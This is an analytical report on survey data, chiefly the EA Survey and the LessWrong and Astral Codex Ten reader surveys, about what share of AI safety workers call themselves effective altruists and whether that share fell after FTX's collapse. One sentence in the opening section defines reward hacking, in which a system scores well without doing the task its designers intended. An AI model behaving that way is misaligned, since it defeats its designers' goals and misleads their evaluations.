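# Survey evidence on whether AI safety workers identify as effective altruists

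## What the question asks and whom it concerns

This report covers survey evidence on what share of people who work on AI safety call themselves effective altruists, and whether that share has fallen since 2022. Effective altruism supplied much of the field's early money and staff, but many people in the field have avoided the name since the crypto exchange FTX failed in November 2022. Neither group keeps a membership list, so any figure has to come from asking people and will depend on how the question was worded and who received it.

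Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Much of the movement's work is unrelated to AI. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists bednets, malaria vaccine trials, the removal of lead from paint and the campaign to build more housing. But many adherents came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity unless people found a way to control it, and a good number of them went to work on that problem, some at the leading AI companies.

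AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's outlook to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated machine intelligence as a possible threat to human existence. It traces the technical programme to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned that worry into five research problems. One of them is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task its designers intended. The field now also includes people who write policy, test models for dangerous abilities or run training programmes. It has long had ties to effective altruism (EA). A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, an undated post on the movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, pointed out that global health and animal welfare were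 causes before EA took them up, whereas AI safety "grew up inside EA".

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. Bankman-Fried had followed the EA advice to "earn to give", which means taking a high-paying job to donate the earnings, and by 2022 he was one of the movement's leading donors. His new fund made grants for AI safety and other causes. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and the company filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned the same week. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

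The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences, reported that engagement with its programmes fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25% in 2025. These figures measure participation, and people can take part without calling themselves effective altruists.

By late 2026, AI safety workers also had a newer reason to decline the label. In mid-September the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Nolan and Forlini describe a run of similar attacks by Trump administration officials, who were using EA to discredit worries about AI more broadly. An AI safety worker who disowns the label in a survey from that autumn may be reacting to these attacks and hardly at all to FTX. A fall in identification with EA between 2022 and 2026 would therefore not show, on its own, what caused it.

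### Four ways to be an effective altruist

A person can be an effective altruist in at least four senses, and surveys tend to run them together.

In the broadest sense, an effective altruist is someone who agrees with the movement's ideas. Such a person thinks that people should compare ways of doing good and favour the best, and usually accepts some form of cause neutrality, the view that people should work on whichever problem lets them do the most good. Working on AI safety is weak evidence of this agreement. Another commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* wrote that many "EA" AI safety people, in his experience, do not accept cause neutrality and are simply worried about a threat they expect soon. They may look like effective altruists to outsiders, and may even call themselves effective altruists, without holding a view central to the movement.

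People belong to the community through what they do, such as going to the conferences, posting on the Forum, or finding their friends and jobs there. They can leave it without changing their beliefs. For example, someone whose work no longer overlaps much with what most members discuss can stop going to the conferences and keep giving to the same charities for the same reasons.

A student who joined a university EA group in 2018, read about AI there and later took a job in AI safety entered the field through EA, whatever that student thinks of the movement now. This route seems to matter less than it did. According to Olvera, AI safety has built its own channels for recruiting people, many newcomers join because they care about AI "not because of EA", and the field is in practice becoming a separate movement. Olvera is well connected, but this is an impression not backed by a count. An anecdote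 in the comments on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* is consistent with it. The commenter had met someone at the 2023 EA conference in London who had already completed an AI safety fellowship but had not known, until somebody suggested going, that such conferences discussed AI safety.

The two questions at the top of this section are about self-identification, which is a person's own statement that a label applies to them. Many people who meet every other criterion reject the label. Some find it presumptuous, since calling oneself an effective altruist can sound like claiming to be a better person than others. Others call themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning that they are close to the community but don't claim the label.

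Marta, an invented researcher, tests language models at a nonprofit. She scores high on the ideas because she gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and chose her job by asking where she could do the most good. She scores perhaps a half on community because she attends one EA conference a year, mostly to interview candidates, and never reads the Forum. She entered the field through a doctorate in machine learning and a job advertisement, and EA played no part in it. In 2021 she would have called herself an effective altruist, but now she calls herself "adjacent".

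Marta would count as an effective altruist if asked about her giving, but not if asked how she found her job. Only asking her twice about the label would reveal the change since 2021, and even then she would have to turn "adjacent" into a yes or a no if those were the only options. A worker's route into the field never changes, so the share who came through EA can fall only as people leave and others arrive. The share who accept the label could fall faster, even within a week, if a news story embarrassed enough of them.

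Scholarly descriptions of the field as an EA project do not establish whether AI safety workers identify as effective altruists either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and described a close-knit community with roots in EA and in longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly to what we should do now. This is good evidence of the culture's origins. But forums and prize competitions are where the EA-influenced part of the field gathers, so an observer there would miss many people who work on AI safety but do not take part in such activities.

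### Who counts as an AI safety worker

A survey's target population is the whole group it is meant to describe. Here it is AI safety workers, meaning people whose main paid or grant-funded work, whether in research, policy or support roles, aims to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. This excludes volunteers, students who have only taken a course, and engineers who do a little safety work on the side.

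It also deliberately leaves out any test of belief. *Whose Safety?* (2026), again drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, describes the field as a community of researchers who worry about long-term and catastrophic risks, work in similar ways and share many funders. That boundary may be right for a study of intellectual culture, but using it to count effective altruists is close to circular, because it admits people partly for having the outlook and funders that go with EA. It might also exclude a civil servant who tests models.

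*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the most detailed public count of the workforce. It estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. (The totals in the text and tables differ slightly.) McAleese looked for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. For non-technical organisations, this often meant guessing what fraction of the staff to include.

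Readers soon found errors in both directions. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed at 10 people in the table, put the actual number of technical people there at about 18. One from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI also raised a more basic objection, that the method misses people who do the same work outside organisations known for AI safety, especially in academia. McAleese agreed that the number was a proxy.

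So 1,100 is probably low. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same criticism and suggests "a few thousand" people, a less precise figure for a similar group. The difference matters for percentages, since 500 self-described effective altruists would be 45% of a field of 1,100 but 17% of a field of 3,000.

Most of the uncertainty is about four groups. There are reasons to expect each group to answer the question of whether they identify as effective altruists differently from the staff of a nonprofit founded by EA donors.

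Employees of the AI companies are the hardest to count. McAleese's tables show 105 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made her own rough count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, she found roughly 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. For OpenAI alone, McAleese's figure is 25 and Olson's is about 200. The two counts probably use different definitions of "safety", since six months of growth cannot explain a gap that large. A team that filters harmful outputs from a commercial chatbot, for example, could be included or excluded depending on the definition.

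Even on the narrow count, about an eighth of the total are government staff. McAleese's tables put 135 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of them came from EA circles. Others are career officials who may never have had reason to think about the effective altruist label, and American officials have had an obvious reason not to claim it since September 2026.

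University groups on the technical list add up to about 130, and the undercount is probably worst there, because a professor who works on the robustness of neural networks may be doing AI safety by any functional test without using the term. Outside universities, too, Olvera writes of people in the field who work on chips, cybersecurity or export controls and "would rather not be called 'AI safety'", let alone EA. A survey that recruits people by asking for AI safety researchers will tend to lose them before they reach any question about EA.

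The other difficulty is how to count fellows. Research fellowships pay newcomers for a few months of mentored work, and the programmes were on course to graduate 2,000 or more people in 2026. Under the definition above, a full-time fellow is an AI safety worker while the grant lasts. Someone on a three-month programme adds only a quarter of a person to a count of full-time equivalents but is a whole respondent in a survey, and may well be more willing to answer it than a busy team leader. A sample open to fellows can therefore describe people trying to enter the field more than people with jobs in it.

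The size of the workforce also affects the question about change. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 people in January 2023, two months after FTX failed, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. McAleese's own figure for 2022 was also 400. Part of the rise to 1,100 reflects better counting, because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed, but much of it must be real growth. Most people in the field in 2025 had probably joined after FTX collapsed.

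That alone could lower the share. Suppose, with invented percentages, that 60% of the 400 accepted the label in 2022, that all of them stayed and still accept it, and that 30% of the 700 newcomers accept it. The share falls from 60% to 41% even though nobody has changed their mind. To distinguish this from people dropping the label, researchers would have to follow the same individuals over time, or at least ask respondents when they joined the field.

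### Reaching them

A sampling frame is the list or channel that a survey's organisers can use to reach respondents. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who received it and ignored it. Social-desirability bias is the error that arises when people adjust their answers towards what they think others will approve of.

Bias is hard to avoid in surveys of this field. There is no register of AI safety workers to sample at random, so organisers recruit through mailing lists, forums and personal invitations, and EA organisations built many of these channels. The socially approved answer also depends on the setting, since identifying as an effective altruist may be welcome on the EA Forum but unwelcome in a government office.

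No known survey has asked a representative sample of AI safety staff whether they identify as effective altruists. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed people in "Safe & Ethical AI research", which includes fairness, social science and ethics theory as well as alignment. Its background questions include area of research and years of experience, but its respondents could not represent AI safety workers without considerable sorting. The surveys that do provide evidence on EA identification recruited respondents through the EA community, a particular blog, invitations or an alignment network.

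## The Effective Altruism Survey and the AI safety workers in it

The Effective Altruism Survey, or EA Survey, is a questionnaire for people in the EA community. Some respondents work on AI safety, although the survey was not designed to study them. It is the longest-running attempt to find out who identifies as an effective altruist.

The groups .impact and Charity Science released the first Effective Altruism Survey in May 2014. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also does commissioned work for EA funders and charities, runs it now. *Effective Altruism Survey*, a topic page on the EA Forum, lists posts from waves in 2014, 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and from a supplement at the end of 2023, though it describes the survey as annual. A reader of Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest of the 2024 results, asked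 why there had been no survey in 2025.

The EA Survey's main users are EA organisations that want to know how people discover the movement, which causes they favour and whether they are happy in the community. An EA fund paid half the cost of the 2024 survey, according to *2024 version of the EA Survey*, in which Rethink Priorities sought funding for the other half.

### How people come to take it

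The organisers of the first survey had no membership list to sample from, so they advertised it wherever they expected effective altruists to see it (Hurford, Reese and colleagues, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*). The survey page had 2,408 visitors, of whom 1,146 answered the question about the label. Many of the others may have decided that the survey was not for them.

The channels that bring people to the survey have changed a lot since 2014. The biggest that year was LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a central subject. It supplied 288 of the 813 respondents who identified as effective altruists, and those 288 were more likely than the rest to support work on existential risk. In 2018 the LessWrong link brought in 22 people out of 3,537, while the official EA newsletter brought in 1,228, according to Whetstone and Hurford (2018), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*.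 By 2024 the biggest channel was direct email (29.4% of respondents), followed by 80,000 Hours (18.5%) and the blog Astral Codex Ten (14.6%). The share of respondents who care about AI can therefore change just because the organisers posted the link in different places.

None of the 23 channels that Whetstone and Hurford tracked was an AI company, a machine learning mailing list or an AI safety institute. Any AI safety researcher who took the 2018 survey probably found it through the EA newsletter or a friend who passed on the link.

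Anyone who finds the survey may fill it in. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited people who "broadly identify with effective altruism, or are at all engaged" with the community. The main part took about ten minutes, and one respondent would win $1,000 to give to charity. Despite this broad invitation, a safety engineer at Google DeepMind who has never been to an EA event would reasonably assume that the survey wasn't meant for them.

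### Identifiers and subscribers

The most detailed results on the label come from Whetstone (2018), who compared people who accept both the ideas and the label with people who accept only the ideas, in *EA Survey Series 2018*. Three yes/no questions defined the groups. The first two asked whether respondents had heard of effective altruism and whether they agreed, in broad terms, with its main ideas. The third was "Could you, however loosely, be described as 'an Effective Altruist'?"

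Whetstone called people who said yes to everything "identifiers" and people who said yes to the ideas but no to the label "subscribers". There were 2,582 identifiers (90%) and 302 subscribers (10%).

The 90% is a share of the people who had said they broadly agree with EA, so it leaves out anyone who disagreed or who quit the survey before the question about the label. Of all 3,537 people in the 2018 survey, 73% identified as effective altruists. In 2014, Hurford and colleagues found that 82% of respondents who had heard of EA and answered the label question accepted the label, but they had not first excluded people who rejected EA's ideas. The rise from 82% to 90% is therefore not evidence that the label became more popular.

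Most other reports from those years are no help because they covered only people who accepted the label, which leaves out any AI safety researcher who took the survey and declined it. Whetstone and Hurford dropped 315 respondents who did not accept the label, and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, the report on demographics, describes the 2,607 who remained. The counts differ slightly between reports.

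Readers objected to the wording of the label question. One commenter wrote that "could you be described" is largely about what other people would say and sets a very low bar, something like whether it would be unreasonable for anybody to call you an effective altruist. The commenter thought plenty of people might say yes to that and no to "do you identify as an EA", and had been in that position for a couple of years. Another commenter had recognised themselves in Whetstone's description of a subscriber, but realised on reading the actual questions that they would have counted as an identifier, because they volunteered regularly and other people would definitely describe them as an effective altruist.

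The commenters are right, and the problem is serious for AI safety, where many people are close to the community but wary of its name. Marta, the invented researcher from the previous section, calls herself "adjacent", but she donates and attends an EA conference every year, so she could hardly deny that someone might loosely describe her as an effective altruist. In Whetstone's analysis, she would count as identifying as one. The 90% figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of that sample who would have called themselves effective altruists.

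The two groups had similar ages, genders and jobs, but they differed in how much they did within EA:

| 2018 EA Survey | Identifiers | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2,582 | 302 |
| Involved in EA before 2014 | 21% | 9% |
| Took the Giving What We Can pledge | 33% | 5% |
| Belong to a local EA group | 33% | 7% |
| Volunteer for an EA cause | 32% | 14% |
| Do not plan to donate in the coming year | 12% | 22% |
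| Rank AI risk as the top cause | 16% | 9% |
| Rank climate change as the top cause | 13% | 19% |

Some of these gaps come from the question itself. The commenter who volunteered suggested that volunteers say yes because they know how others see them. If so, their answers are weak evidence of attachment to the movement. The same could be true of people who took the pledge, since pledging is one of the most recognisable things an effective altruist can do.

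The subscribers of 2018 also look very different from the AI safety workers who avoid the label today. Most were newcomers at the edge of the community. Of the subscribers, 56% belonged to no EA group, even online, and 59% did not know of a local group. Whetstone thought many might come to identify as effective altruists as they got more involved. Someone who has worked in AI safety for eight years and stopped using the label after FTX knows the community well and has moved away from identifying with it. The 10% from 2018 is therefore a poor guide to how common such people are.

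If everyone answered the question about causes, about 413 identifiers and 27 subscribers put AI risk first. So roughly 94% of the respondents who cared most about AI identified as effective altruists, slightly more than in the sample as a whole. But most of them probably did not work in AI safety, and they came to the survey largely through EA channels. A survey of AI safety staff that recruited in the same way would probably also produce a very high percentage.

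### Engagement instead of identity

From 2019 the survey also asked respondents to rate their engagement with EA on a five-level scale. Someone at the lowest level has heard of EA but does not engage with it. Someone with "moderate" engagement has followed several podcasts, articles or events and sometimes considers EA principles when choosing a job or a charity. "Considerable" engagement might include attending an EA Global conference, and "high" engagement means being heavily involved in the community, perhaps by leading an EA group or working at an EA-aligned organisation. Analysts usually group the top two levels as high engagement and the other three as low.

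The 2019 survey still asked about the label, and the analysts left out about 360 people who said no either to the ideas or to the label. Of the excluded people who rated their engagement, the largest group, about 105 people, chose "moderate". Someone can evidently follow EA podcasts, use EA reasoning now and then, and still say no to one of these questions.

The published results from 2024 now divide respondents mainly by engagement, and the reports on demographics, causes and recruitment give no figures for how many respondents identify as effective altruists. This change is sensible for EA organisations, which mostly want to know who takes part and who does the work. A commenter in 2018 had already asked for less about identity and more about contribution.

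For AI safety workers, however, engagement is a poor proxy for identifying as an effective altruist, because the description of the top level uses a job as an example. A researcher at a nonprofit that EA donors founded might choose "high" because of the job alone, even if that researcher rejects the label. A researcher at OpenAI with the same beliefs and friends might choose "moderate" because of their different employer.

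### AI safety in the 2022 and 2024 waves

Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published how many AI safety workers were in either wave, how engaged they were, or how they feel about the label. Its *EA Survey 2024* lists the planned reports, which cover demographics, how people get involved, cause prioritisation, community information and geography, but not people who work in a particular field.

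The Effective Altruism Survey's 2024 careers results come closest to identifying AI safety workers, but the categories describe a type of work and leave out the problem it addresses. "Research", for example, includes both someone who tests language models for deception and an economist who studies malaria. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, far fewer than in 2022. When asked for their main career strategy, 18.5% chose research, 15% chose earning to give and 14% were still deciding. In 2022, 10.2% had chosen earning to give and 19.6% had been undecided. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than the others to choose research (22.1% against 14%) and government and policy (12.8% against 7.2%).

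The 2024 survey added a question about people's main approach to doing good, and 28.7% answered that they worked full time on an impactful cause. The share was 42.4% among highly engaged respondents and 11.7% among the rest. If everyone answered the question, 28.7% is about 600 people across all causes, including animal welfare and global health. The number of established AI safety workers in the sample must be well below that, although some people on AI safety fellowships may have chosen "building skills" instead.

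According to Ballan, around 70% of the roughly 1,850 people who answered the Effective Altruism Survey's questions about causes rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global health and poverty. AI risks and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them.

Engagement was by far the strongest predictor of these ratings. Highly engaged respondents gave higher ratings to AI risks, animal welfare and the growth of the EA movement, while less engaged respondents gave higher ratings to climate change and global health. When respondents divided EA's resources between broad types of cause, the highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks, and the less engaged gave 29.7%. The 2022 wave showed a similar pattern, and its highly engaged respondents rated AI risk highest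 on average.

The survey's link between concern about AI and involvement in EA does not establish that AI safety workers are among the most committed effective altruists, for two reasons. First, thinking that AI risk deserves more resources is different from working on it. About 35% of respondents, or some 650 people, said that AI risks should be the top priority, which is more than the number who worked full time on any cause at all. Second, the survey mostly misses people who worry about AI but have nothing to do with EA. A DeepMind engineer with no interest in the movement, for example, is unlikely to take it. Without such people, concern about AI and involvement in EA will look more closely linked than they are among AI safety workers in general.

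Rethink Priorities could probably fill some of this gap. In the comments on *Please take the EA Survey 2024*, a member of the survey team encouraged decision-makers to ask for results relevant to their work and said the team could often produce a custom analysis within a day. The survey can also follow some individuals over time, since people who took it in 2022 and consented could have some of their old answers pre-filled in 2024. The team has already matched respondents across the two waves to see whether left-wing members had changed their politics or dropped out. If both waves had asked about the effective altruist label, the same method could show how many people had given it up.

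### Why the percentage runs the wrong way

Even if Rethink Priorities published a count showing that 10% of the effective altruists surveyed work on AI safety, that would not establish what share of AI safety workers are effective altruists. The two shares can be very different.

To convert one into the other requires the size of both groups:

share of AI safety workers who are effective altruists = (number of effective altruists × share of them who work on AI safety) ÷ number of AI safety workers

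If 2,000 respondents accept the label and 10% of them work on AI safety (both figures are invented), then 200 AI safety workers who took the survey accept the label. An estimate based on the 2019 wave suggested that the survey had reached around 40% of highly engaged effective altruists. One of the checks behind this estimate was a poll in a chat workspace shared by three EA organisations, where 11 of 28 people said they had taken the survey. If AI safety workers who accept the label respond at the same 40% rate, there are 500 of them in the world. If only 25% respond, another invented figure, there are 800.

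The last step is to divide by the size of the field. The low estimate of that size is McAleese's count of 1,100, and the high estimate is 3,000, an interpretation of Qureshi's "a few thousand".

| Share of AI safety workers who accept the label | Field of 1,100 | Field of 2,000 | Field of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of them took the survey | 45% | 25% | 17% |
| 25% of them took the survey | 73% | 40% | 27% |

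The survey result of 10% is compatible with effective altruists making up anywhere from a sixth to nearly three quarters of the field. Most of the uncertainty is about people who did not respond, so better data on the respondents would not narrow the range much.

A more direct approach would be to report the percentage of respondents working on AI safety who identify as effective altruists, rather than the percentage of effective altruists who work on AI safety. This needs no estimate of the field's size. But it would have the same weakness as the 94% figure from 2018, since the sample would consist mainly of AI safety workers close enough to EA to hear about the survey and want to take it.

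The conversion problem is just as bad for trends. In the invented example from the previous section, the share of the field that accepted the label fell from 60% to 41%, while the number of people who accepted it rose from 240 to 450. Suppose the EA community stayed at 6,500 people throughout, the central estimate from the 2019 wave (90% interval 4,700 to 10,000). The share of effective altruists who work on AI safety would then have risen from 3.7% to 6.9%. The EA Survey alone would show AI safety workers becoming more common among effective altruists, while effective altruists went from a majority to a minority of AI safety workers.

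## The LessWrong census and the Astral Codex Ten reader surveys

The long-running LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten surveys recruit readers of websites where people have argued about AI risk for years. Many respondents have no attachment to effective altruism, so the results include people whom the EA Survey would probably miss.

In most of the recent waves, respondents could answer "yes", "sorta" or "no" when asked about EA. No other published scale comes closer to distinguishing effective altruists, EA-adjacent people and people who are neither. The EA Survey offered only "yes" or "no".

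"Sorta" differs from "EA-adjacent". Some people call themselves adjacent to decline the EA label, and they might answer "no". Others might answer "sorta" because they give to an EA charity but have never met another effective altruist, and would be happy to be more involved. The "sorta" group therefore includes both people becoming more involved in EA and people moving away from it.

### The LessWrong census

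LessWrong's users have surveyed one another on and off since 2009. Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, ran most of the early censuses. The tradition faded after 2016, and a user called Screwtape revived it with the census described in *2022 survey results* (2023).

The 2023 census had 558 responses over 32 days. Respondents saw a list of related communities and said whether they considered themselves a member of each. For effective altruism, 153 people said "yes" (28.2%), 188 said "sorta" (34.7%) and 201 said "no" (37.1%). Without the "sorta" option, between 28% and 63% could have said "yes", depending on how that group answered.

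The question is about membership, which is closer to taking part in the community than to accepting the label. Someone who accepts the label but avoids the conferences and the Forum might say no. The same census also had people rate how far various identities, including "Effective Altruist", applied to them on a scale from 1 to 7. The mean rating for "Effective Altruist" among 469 people was 4.0, the midpoint, compared with 5.4 for "Rationalist". A fifth rated "Effective Altruist" 6 or 7, and 37% rated it below 4. That 37% matches the share who said they were not members, which suggests that the membership wording did not distort the overall picture much, although the two groups may not be the same people.

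Many respondents used the box for other communities to write in AI safety, which the organiser had not thought of as a community. Sixteen people named EA as the most important community in their lives, and five named AI safety. The 2024 census then gave "AI Alignment" its own row, and 62 people said they were members, 75 said "sorta" and 123 said no. In the same census, 69 people said they were members of EA.

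This fits Olvera's impression that AI safety is becoming a movement of its own, since people who work on it can now name a community without mentioning EA. But respondents could say yes to both, and no published table shows how many did. The 62 also include people who follow alignment research as a hobby.

The recent waves look like this:

| LessWrong census | When it ran | Respondents | Yes | Sorta | No |
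|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | From 30 January 2023 | 186 | 39.8% ticked a box | Not offered | Not offered |
| 2023 | December 2023 to January 2024 | 558 | 28.2% | 34.7% | 37.1% |
| 2024 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 279 | 26.0% | 30.6% | 43.4% |
| 2025 | December 2025 to January 2026 | Not published | | | |

The percentages for 2023 and 2024 leave out the few people who skipped the question. The organiser planned to publish the 2025 results in late January 2026, but they do not appear to have come out. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index that includes posts up to mid-February 2026, has an entry for the questionnaire but not for the results.

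The "2022" census opened almost three months after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Every figure in the table is from after the collapse, so the table cannot show how many people stopped calling themselves members that month.

The EA figure for 2022 is 39.8%, or 74 of all 186 respondents. *2022 survey results* gives it as 71.2% because it divides the 74 by 104, which seems to be the number of people who ticked at least one community. Comparing that 71.2% with the 28.2% from 2023 would greatly exaggerate the fall. Screwtape's 2022 summary also describes the median LessWronger as someone who considers themselves an effective altruist, which the full sample does not support.

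The drop from 39.8% in 2022 to 28.2% in 2023 doesn't show that people left effective altruism. In 2022 respondents could only tick a box or leave it empty, but in 2023 they could also answer "sorta". Suppose nobody's attitude changed, and everyone who said yes in 2023 would have ticked the box in 2022, along with a third of those who said "sorta". The 2022 figure would then be 39.8%. A third is plausible, so the new scale could account for the entire drop.

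That leaves 2023 and 2024, which used the same scale. The share saying yes fell by 2.2 percentage points and the share saying no rose by 6.3. To judge whether such changes mean anything, one first has to ask how much the figures would vary by chance. If n people are drawn at random and a share p of them say yes, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 28.2% plus or minus 3.8 points for the 2023 census and 26.0% plus or minus 5.3 points for 2024. The margin on the difference between the two samples is about 6.5 points, larger than the margin on either, so the fall of 2.2 points is well within it. The rise in "no" answers is just under its margin of about 7.2 points. LessWrong users may have drifted away from EA, but these two waves don't establish that they did.

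The formula also understates the uncertainty, because the respondents weren't a random sample. Half as many people took the census in 2024, and about 52% of them said they had taken an earlier one, up from 31% the year before. If long-standing users feel differently about EA from newcomers, the totals could move by several points without anyone changing their mind.

The LessWrong censuses from before FTX are of little use as a baseline. They did cover effective altruism, as LessWrong's index lists a 2015 analysis of effective altruists and their donations and a 2016 instalment on charity and effective altruism. They were also much bigger, with 1,503 respondents in 2014 and 3,083 in 2016. But the 2016 organisers advertised their survey across the blogs and social networks to which LessWrong's users had scattered, whereas Screwtape deliberately did not advertise the 2022 one. More than six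 years also passed between the 2016 census and the next one in the table, so any change over that period could have happened long before Bankman-Fried was famous.

### The Astral Codex Ten surveys

Astral Codex Ten is Scott Alexander's blog, which was called Slate Star Codex until 2020. Its surveys are at least ten times larger than the recent LessWrong censuses, and they ask about the label itself. The old Slate Star Codex form asked "Do you identify as an effective altruist?", and the same question appears in the published results of the most recent survey. The blog's readers are a broader group than LessWrong's users, and a much smaller share of them say yes.

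The blog's write-ups do not normally cover the EA answers, so they have to be collected from people who analysed the data for other reasons. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2020* reports 8,043 respondents, of whom about 7,000 agreed to have their answers released. Sempere (2023), in *Prevalence of belief in “human biodiversity” amongst self-reported EA respondents*, used the released data to study an unrelated question and counted 993 self-reported effective altruists, or about 14.2% of 7,000. His breakdown of the same group adds up to only 943, or 13.5%.

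For 2022, the blog had 7,341 respondents, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2022*. *2022 survey results* gives the answers from the public file, which Screwtape had looked up to compare the two communities. A later breakdown, which appears to come from the 2025 file, completes the series:

| Blog survey | Respondents | Answers counted | Yes | Sorta | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
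| 2020 | 8,043 | About 7,000 | 13.5% to 14.2% | Not published | Not published |
| 2022 | 7,341 | 6,868 | 13.2% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| 2024 | 5,981 | Not published | | | |
| 2025 | 5,975 | 5,530 | 11.9% | 33.5% | 54.7% |

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* provides a public data file but does not report the split between respondents who identify as effective altruists and those who do not. No results from a 2026 survey appear to have been published.

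The samples are large enough to detect small changes. Between 2022 and 2025, the share saying yes fell by 1.4 percentage points (margin of error ±1.2), and the share saying no rose by 3.0 points (±1.8). Both changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce. The share saying "sorta" fell by 1.6 points, which is about the size of the margin of error for that change.

So identification with EA among the people who take this survey probably declined, but not by much. The share who said yes in 2025 was about nine-tenths of the 2022 share. Part of the decline may come from a change in who answered. The number of respondents fell by nearly a fifth over the same period, and if effective altruists were a little more likely than other readers to lose interest in the blog or the survey, the share would fall even if nobody gave up the label.

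The immediate effect of FTX's collapse is harder to determine. These surveys tend to run around the turn of the year, and the 2022 one was probably open in the weeks after the collapse, which would leave 2020 as the only earlier reading. Of the roughly 7,000 people in each file, 13.5% or 14.2% answered yes in 2020 and 13.0% did in 2022. The change is too small to interpret, because the 2020 count is uncertain and both totals are rounded. The figures are still some evidence against large numbers dropping the label, since the 2022 share would have been about 7% if half of the blog's effective altruists had done so that winter.

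Between 2022 and 2025, some people embarrassed by FTX might have moved from "yes" to "sorta" while others moved from "sorta" to "no", leaving the middle group about the same size. The totals from those years fit that pattern, but they also fit a few hundred people moving straight from "yes" to "no". Only answers from the same individuals in both years could distinguish the two.

The blog's readers and LessWrong's users also overlap, so the two series are not independent evidence. In the "2022" LessWrong census, 48% of respondents had also taken that year's blog survey. Both series show "no" rising after 2022, but this is unsurprising given the overlap, and the second series should add only a little to confidence in the first.

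Neither total is much evidence about AI safety workers, because they are a small minority of the respondents. Suppose that 150 of the 5,530 people in the 2025 breakdown worked on AI safety, and that the share of them who identified as effective altruists had halved since 2022, from 60% to 30% (only the 5,530 is a real figure). With 45 fewer yeses, the overall figure would fall by 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error.

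### Splitting the answers by occupation

To study AI safety workers with these surveys, an analyst would have to pick them out of the public files. This is simple, and Sempere's published code does most of it. The code loads the file, keeps only the rows where the EA answer is "Yes", and counts how those people answered another question. The analyst would need to reverse the order, keeping the rows of people in the right occupation and then counting their EA answers.

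The trouble is finding the right occupation. The closest category in the LessWrong census is "Computers (AI)", which 82 people chose in 2023. Even if all 82 worked on AI safety, the result would be rough. The margin is widest when the true share is near 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 82) = 0.108, or about 11 points

A result of 50% would therefore be compatible with anything from 39% to 61%. The margin of error would probably be wider in the public file, because some respondents ask to be left out. About a third did so in the "2022" census. If a third of the 82 had done the same, 55 would remain and the margin would be 13 points either way.

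Change over time is even harder to measure, because the category had only 32 people in the "2022" census, 82 in 2023 and 41 in 2024. If the true share were around 30%, the measured share would have to change by about 17 points between 2023 and 2024 to be distinguishable from chance. Combining the years would help less than it seems to, since many of the same people take the census each year.

And not all of the 82 worked on AI safety. The category covers anyone who works on or studies AI, including engineers who build recommendation systems and students in their first machine learning course. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of the 82 worked on safety, and that 12 of those 20 (60%) and 12 of the other 62 (19%) said they belonged to the EA community. The rate for the whole category would be 29%, almost the same as the 28.2% for the entire census. From that rate, an analyst would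 conclude that people in AI are no different from other LessWrong users, and would miss the much higher rate among safety workers.

The category also misses most non-technical workers, who make up nearly half of McAleese's count. On the census form they would probably have chosen law, business, economics or "other".

One way to narrow the search is to look for people who chose "Computers (AI)" and also said they work for a nonprofit. This would exclude most commercial engineers, but it would also exclude the safety staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI and leave very few respondents. In 2023 only 36 respondents worked for a nonprofit of any kind. Even if all of them had been AI safety workers, the margin of error would have been 16 percentage points.

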